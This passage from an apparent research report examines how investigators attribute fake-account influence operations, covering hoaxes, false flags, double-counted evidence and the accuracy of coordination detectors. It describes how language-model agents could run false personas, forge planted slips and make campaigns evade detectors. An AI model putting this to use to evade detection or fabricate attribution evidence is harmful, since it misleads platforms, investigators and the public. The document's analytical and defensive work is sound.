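Accounts and proxies cost extra. Only about a tenth of the accounts that IntelEye says it bought worked, so each usable one cost about ten times the purchase price. An operator can also steal what they need, like the Telegram fraudster whose access keys for Gemini were mostly stolen. Payment records for stolen keys would lead to the victims.

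Cryptocurrency and resellers make payments harder to trace. Many cryptocurrencies record every transfer publicly, but under an address instead of a name. An exchange that converts the money may hold identity documents, but these can be fake. The Internet Research Agency's operators allegedly used fake driving licences to maintain accounts at exchanges. A reseller may buy accounts or computing power in bulk, so the original supplier has only the reseller's details. Investigators then have to get the reseller's customer records, if it kept any.

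One person working alone needs no payroll, performance reviews or reports to a client. No colleague can leak the files, and if the operator is also the sponsor, there is no contract to find. But a lone operator has to buy everything personally, and may use the same card, phone number or email address for several purchases. If investigators have a suspect's name, they can ask suppliers for those records and compare them with the network's accounts. Otherwise they would need a lead, like the tip that started the RT case, to find one small, ordinary customer among thousands.

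## False links, planted mistakes and combined evidence

Court records and leaks can correct a mistaken attribution, but they usually appear years later. By then a platform may have suspended genuine users, or reporters may have called them foreign agents. Investigators make these mistaken attributions because accounts can share traits without sharing an operator, and because people sometimes plant evidence.

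### When accounts share something else

| What the accounts share | Why they look like one network | What could show the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | Supporters repost the same items within minutes | Comparison with other supporters of that cause |
| Software, a proxy or a model | Same addresses, app names or phrasing | A count of unrelated customers who look the same |
| An influence-for-hire firm | Same staff and infrastructure | Separate contracts, payments or instructions |
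| A previous owner | Same creation dates and registration data | Activity after the sale |

When one firm runs fake accounts for two clients, an investigator is right to link the accounts to one operator but wrong to name either client as the sponsor of all of them. Bought accounts may also contain the previous owner's mistakes. An old post in the wrong language may only show where an account came from, so investigators should look for signs of a sale, such as a new name after a long silence.

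A model vendor's customer may not be the operator either. OpenAI found a network it called "Bet Bot", made up of football-themed X accounts that promoted gambling sites and used its models through a startup in Israel. That connection alone doesn't show whether the startup ran the accounts or only supplied software to whoever did.

Accounts run by opposing states can look as if they are working together. Wang and colleagues had reported that thirteen states were coordinating their influence operations. Pantè and colleagues tested this on 26 campaigns, comparing the accounts with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. They ran 197 tests on pairs of states and found no significant sign of coordination. Accounts from the Egyptian and UAE operations had seemed unusually connected to Qatari ones, but the p-value for their retweets was 0.49, so the difference could easily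 be chance. Egypt and the UAE were in a bitter dispute with Qatar for several of those years, which gave the two sides reasons to engage with each other. The tests compared whole groups of accounts, so they could have missed a handful that were working together.

### The Hamilton 68 dashboard

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, ran a public dashboard called Hamilton 68 from August 2017 to December 2018. It showed which hashtags, topics and links were popular among more than 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance connected to Russian influence activities. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret. Many reporters and politicians treated the accounts as Russian bots.

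In January 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter messages about the dashboard as part of The Twitter Files. Some Twitter executives had wanted to dispute the dashboard publicly, and one of them, Yoel Roth, proposed an ultimatum to the Alliance: "you release the list or we do." Others worried about taking on a politically connected organisation. Taibbi also contacted people on the list, including a British man who said he supported Ukraine and called his listing nonsense.

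The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet* replied that the dashboard's makers had never claimed it showed only Russian bots. They had chosen networks that engaged with content from Russian media and influence operations, then used an algorithm to pick the most influential accounts, without checking every one. They had written at the time that some accounts were "real users" and that many were not in Russia. The Alliance also denied that the dashboard mostly recorded American conservative talk, saying that the leading topics on most days were Ukraine, Russia and Syria.

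The Alliance did publish these warnings, as it says. But its method could show only that an account engaged with pro-Russian material, and genuine sympathisers do that too. Outsiders could not work out what share of the accounts were genuine because the Alliance would not name them. It had a good reason, since naming them could have exposed ordinary people to harassment. It could still have checked a random sample and published the results, or let another research team do so in confidence.

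The hashtag #releasethememo, part of a Republican campaign in early 2018 to publish a memo critical of the FBI, shows how the data could mislead. Critics said there was no evidence of foreign involvement. The Alliance answered that Twitter's data later showed more than 5,000 mentions by accounts the company had tied to foreign operations. Yet the Alliance had judged at the time that Russian-linked accounts were probably "a very, very small percentage" of the total. Russian accounts used the hashtag, but that is very weak evidence that they made it popular.

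### A leaked prompt that was a hoax

On 18 June 2024, the X account hisvault.eth posted what looked like an error message from a program that used ChatGPT. The message implied that the operator had run out of credits and gave the origin as "RU", according to The Daily Dot's *‘FSB forgot to pay its bill’*. It also contained an instruction, in Russian, to argue in English for the Trump administration. Many people took this as proof of Russian interference, though The Daily Dot later noted that others had thought the post looked wrong.

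OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concluded that somebody had written the message by hand. The message resembled JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs, but it was not valid and got the model's name wrong. These faults are weaker evidence than they seem, since an operator's own badly written software could produce both. OpenAI found more convincing evidence in its records, which showed that a customer, probably in the United States, had used its models to write the X account's earlier replies. The customer had mostly told the model to be argumentative, on subjects from motorcycles to whether the earth is flat, which doesn't look like a Russian election campaign.

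People who thought AI had written some of the account's posts were therefore right, but the error message was not good evidence for it, and they were probably wrong about Russia. One screenshot of the original post showed only five reposts and three likes, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. Most people probably saw the supposed slip without the account's other posts, which could have made them suspicious.

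### False flags

During the 2017 election for a US Senate seat in Alabama, thousands of Russian-looking accounts suddenly followed the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, on Twitter, and the national press reported it. A year later, The New York Times obtained an internal report on a secret project by Democratic technology experts. Jones (2019), the Democrat who beat Moore, attached its articles to a letter asking the Federal Election Commission to investigate. There is no evidence that Jones knew of the project.

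The internal report took credit for "an elaborate 'false flag' operation" to make it seem that a Russian botnet was promoting Moore. It didn't say whether the project had bought the accounts, and Jonathon Morgan, a participant who had also worked on Hamilton 68, told the newspaper that the ruse "does not ring a bell". The report may have claimed credit for someone else's work, as contractors sometimes do. But a write-in candidate whom the project's Facebook page had endorsed went from about 100 Twitter followers to about 10,000, which makes it more likely that the project was adding followers.

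Anyone can follow a public account, and its owner can do little to prevent it. Followers from a known network are therefore almost no evidence that a candidate account is working with the network's operator.

The best-documented false flag was in Olympic Destroyer, malware that shut down thousands of computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Kaspersky Lab's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) explains how the company's researchers first blamed the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea. Files contain traces of the tools used to build them, and these traces can work like a fingerprint. The fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer matched earlier Lazarus files exactly and matched no other file Kaspersky knew of, harmless or malicious.

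The attackers' motives and some of their methods did not fit Lazarus, so the researchers checked each feature of the fingerprint against the code. The features did not match, which meant that someone had forged the fingerprint. Kaspersky also noticed that the attackers had used a commercial VPN and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before, but left the attribution open.

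That caution was sensible, because both services have many customers. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* reports that in October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of a Russian military intelligence unit known as Sandworm, not Sofacy. The indictment alleges that the attackers analysed Lazarus malware in the months before the attack so they could imitate it. No court has tested these accusations.

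### Do agents make fake slips cheaper?

Kaspersky was probably right that no unrelated programmer would produce the Lazarus fingerprint by accident. But a likelihood ratio also has to allow for people who produce the evidence on purpose:

likelihood ratio = (chance of a genuine slip) ÷ (chance of an accidental match + chance of a forgery)

The slip from the start of this report appears in one in 100 pairs of accounts run by the same operator and in one in a million unrelated pairs. The table shows how forgeries would change its value as evidence. The rates are invented.

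| Share of unrelated pairs with a forged slip | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |

Even if forgeries are rare, they can easily outnumber accidental matches, and then they determine what the slip is worth.

Agents should make some forgeries easier. An agent can read every published report on a network, copy the network's odd phrases and keep up a false persona for months before planting a mistake. The people who ran the International Burke Institute campaign told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian, and a forger could just as easily ask a model to add such signs.

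Writing was never the main difficulty in a forgery, though. The hoax of June 2024 took one person and one post. A more convincing fake needs information or access that the forger doesn't have, such as a detail from another persona's private messages or a login from the right device, and better writing can't supply that. Agents will therefore most weaken evidence that anyone can read and copy. Slips that contain unpublished information should keep most of their value, unless the forger has stolen that information or bought it from an insider.

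Agents could also change how often genuine slips happen. If careful software cut them to one in 1,000 pairs while forgeries appeared in one in 10,000, the likelihood ratio would be about 10. If agents slipped more often than people do, the ratio would rise. Nobody has measured either rate.

A planted mistake can still link accounts to one operator. If ten accounts publish the same invented Russian instructions, and nobody had published them before, the ten probably share an operator, though not the Russian one the instructions suggest.

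### Counting the same evidence twice

An investigator can multiply likelihood ratios only when the signals are independent. Suppose two accounts post the same text in the same minute. The investigator knows how often each match occurs:

| Signal | Pairs with a common operator | Unrelated pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | 40% | 0.2% | 200 |
| Same posting times | 40% | 2% | 20 |

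These multiply to 4,000. If the odds of a common operator started at 1 to 1,000, they are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

Now suppose that the unrelated pairs with matching text are customers of one scheduling tool, which sends ready-made posts to all its subscribers at set times, so their posting times match too. The correct method is to multiply the ratio for the text by the ratio for the times among pairs whose text already matches. All of those pairs match in time, whether or not they share an operator, so the second ratio is 1. The combined ratio stays at 200, and the odds that a pair shares an operator are only 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 per cent.

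Such overlaps are hard to measure, so investigators can ask whether a single cause could explain several signals and, if so, count those signals as one. Many of the "Bet Bot" accounts had AI-generated profile pictures, were created in December 2023 or June 2024, and had usernames that didn't match their display names. One seller of ready-made accounts could explain all three. The gambling links are more useful evidence because the seller would not have chosen them.

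The same problem affects software that combines signals. For each pair of accounts, Silva and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the shared retweets, hashtags and links would occur by chance. They warn that the product is useful for ranking accounts but is not a real probability, because neither the signals nor an account's various partners are independent. Using only the strongest signal for each pair scored almost exactly the same as multiplying all three, which suggests that the other two added little information.

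### How well the detectors do

In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Luceri, Pantè and colleagues tested common detection methods against operations from six countries that Twitter had already exposed. With earlier researchers' settings, single signals such as shared links or fast retweets scored between 0.47 and 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best settings raised this to between 0.52 and 0.72, and a network that combined five signals scored 0.83. A classifier trained on the labelled accounts did better still. Across all six countries combined, it found 70 per cent of the operations' accounts, and 95 per cent of the accounts it flagged did belong to the operations.

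These results are better than they would be on a whole platform. About one account in 17 in the data belonged to an operation. Assuming the test used all the accounts the researchers list, the classifier wrongly flagged roughly one genuine account in 450. At that rate, on a platform where one account in 1,000 belonged to an operation, about three-quarters of the flagged accounts would be genuine.

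The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers had every tweet from the operations' accounts but at most 100 from each ordinary user. In the Chinese data, that meant about 2,700 tweets per operation account against 46 per ordinary user, a difference that would by itself make the operation's accounts look more alike. Twitter also never explained how it had identified the accounts. If Twitter used similar signals, the classifier would partly be reproducing its method.

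Such detectors can also fail on campaigns that differ from their training data. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reported that its classifier did worse on new campaigns and on legitimate communities.

Newer tests have other gaps. The nine operations that Silva and colleagues used contained 9,822 accounts, but only 4,937 had shared enough material for the method to assess them. In one Chinese operation, it could assess 124 of 699. The average score of about 0.75 covers only the accounts that could be assessed, and an agent that mostly writes original replies may share too little material to be among them.

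Researchers mostly lack ground truth for agent-run networks, meaning they don't know for certain which accounts belong together. *TeleTwin* dealt with this by creating its own campaigns, so its researchers knew exactly which channels were fake. They had a language model write posts for 5 to 20 invented Telegram channels, then added the posts to real messages from up to 195 channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran.

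| Signal | Easy campaign | Score | Harder campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Same text in every channel | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vaguer post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels in the quiet campaigns would have found at most one fake, even though the scores in the last row still look good. In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the fake channels also flagged 16.6 per cent of the real ones. With ten fake channels among about 195 real ones, only one flagged channel in five would be fake.

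The errors also affected some political groups much more than others. In that case, the software flagged 27 per cent of the channels aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. A different method, which compared wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran. The exact rates are uncertain because some of the groups were this small. Channels that repeat the same sources, such as news aggregators, were most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

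When the researchers replaced the real channels with simulated ones run by a language model, every detector failed. The simulated channels' posts were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real channels' posts, so the fake campaign no longer stood out. All the simulated channels used one model, which probably exaggerates the effect. But if more genuine users let AI write their posts, the same could happen to some degree on real platforms.

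### Checking claims without the platforms' data

Independent researchers have fewer ways to check such results than they had a few years ago. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, in 2024. Even Hamilton 68's successor, which follows only openly state-backed accounts, lost its data from X in July 2023, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. In September 2026, a British expert group concluded that researchers still faced significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

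Without this data, an outsider can often confirm that a named account existed and what it posted, but can't collect the ordinary accounts needed for comparison. That makes it hard to estimate how often unrelated accounts would look the same, and most false links come from getting that estimate wrong.

Access may improve in the European Union. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers data, and regulators have now designated ChatGPT as one of those search engines (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). It isn't clear that the requirement covers customers' chats. In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan for opening its data to researchers and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026). The law concerns risks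 to the EU, so it may not help someone studying a network aimed at Kenya.

Investigators can make their own claims easier to check by publishing:

- the accounts and archived copies of their posts, or a list that another team can examine in confidence if some of the owners may be genuine;
- the rule that selected the accounts and its settings, since *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025) found that the choice of grouping algorithm strongly affected the results;
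- how many unrelated accounts they checked for the same trait, and how many had it;
- which findings came from the same tip or the same data, so that readers don't count them twice;
- separate confidence levels for the shared operator, the operator's identity and the sponsor.

If investigators publish every signal they used, operators learn what to avoid and forgers learn what to copy. Investigators may reasonably hold back one distinctive signal to help them recognise the network if it returns. They should also record the date each signal became public, because a match that first appears after that date could be an imitation.
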